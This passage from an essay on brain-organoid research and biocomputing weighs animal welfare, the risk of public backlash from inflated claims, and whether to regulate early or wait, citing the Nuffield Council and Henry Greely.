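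The clearest welfare concern is for the animals, because nobody seriously doubts that a rat can suffer. Even organoids that are never put into an animal can require the use of mice, because some laboratories grow them in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumours. The Nuffield Council's figures imply that one mouse supplies enough for 64 to 192 organoids. An experiment with 1,000 organoids would then use between 5 and 16 mice, which is more than the expected number of sentient organoids in the earlier invented example.

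This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't justify ignoring sentience. Ishida and colleagues still want researchers to look for morally relevant traits as new kinds of organoid appear. The work also overlaps, because a register of each project's cell source, tissue type and purpose would help people who care about consent, weapons or animals as much as those who care about sentience. The objection is a stronger reason not to spend scarce committee time on whether today's small cultures are suffering.

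### Inflated claims and early rules

Many organoid scientists who study disease fear that talk of "sentience" or "organoid intelligence" could provoke a public backlash and then broad restrictions on their own work. According to the Nuffield Council, some also doubt that organoid computers will usefully complement AI in the near future. Medical research could then be restricted because of promises about biocomputing that aren't kept.

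A public backlash has restricted research before. Greely recalls that after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, public discussion moved almost overnight from one lamb to armies of cloned warriors, and countries began banning human cloning long before anyone had cloned a human embryo. The patient advocates at Asilomar didn't want research to slow down either. But scientists also have an interest in keeping the subject quiet. Greely suggests that some scientists take the ethical questions seriously because they fear doing something terrible, and others because they fear terrible headlines. The risk of a backlash is a strong reason to stop exaggerating, as the disputed title of the Pong paper did for most readers, but it doesn't justify a decision to stop checking for sentience.

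Some researchers want firm limits now. One quoted in The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation* thinks it important to restrict work that aims to create organoids with states resembling consciousness or the capacity for pain. One practical reason to act early is that once a company has sold thousands of devices, a new rule could make its customers' equipment useless, and the company would have money and staff to oppose it. Today, requiring cloud users to state their purpose would affect few people and cost very little.

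The Nuffield Council warns that regulation written too soon may impose limits out of proportion to the risks, or become obsolete if the science develops unexpectedly. But if governments wait, a scandal could push politicians into hurried legislation. The Council therefore wants the British government to work out flexible options now for regulating new biotechnologies, and to bring them into force when the evidence justifies them. This approach would suit biocomputing fairly well, since nobody has built most of the features that would justify stricter rules. But ministers could act in time only if they knew what laboratories and companies were building, and no country is known to keep a complete record.
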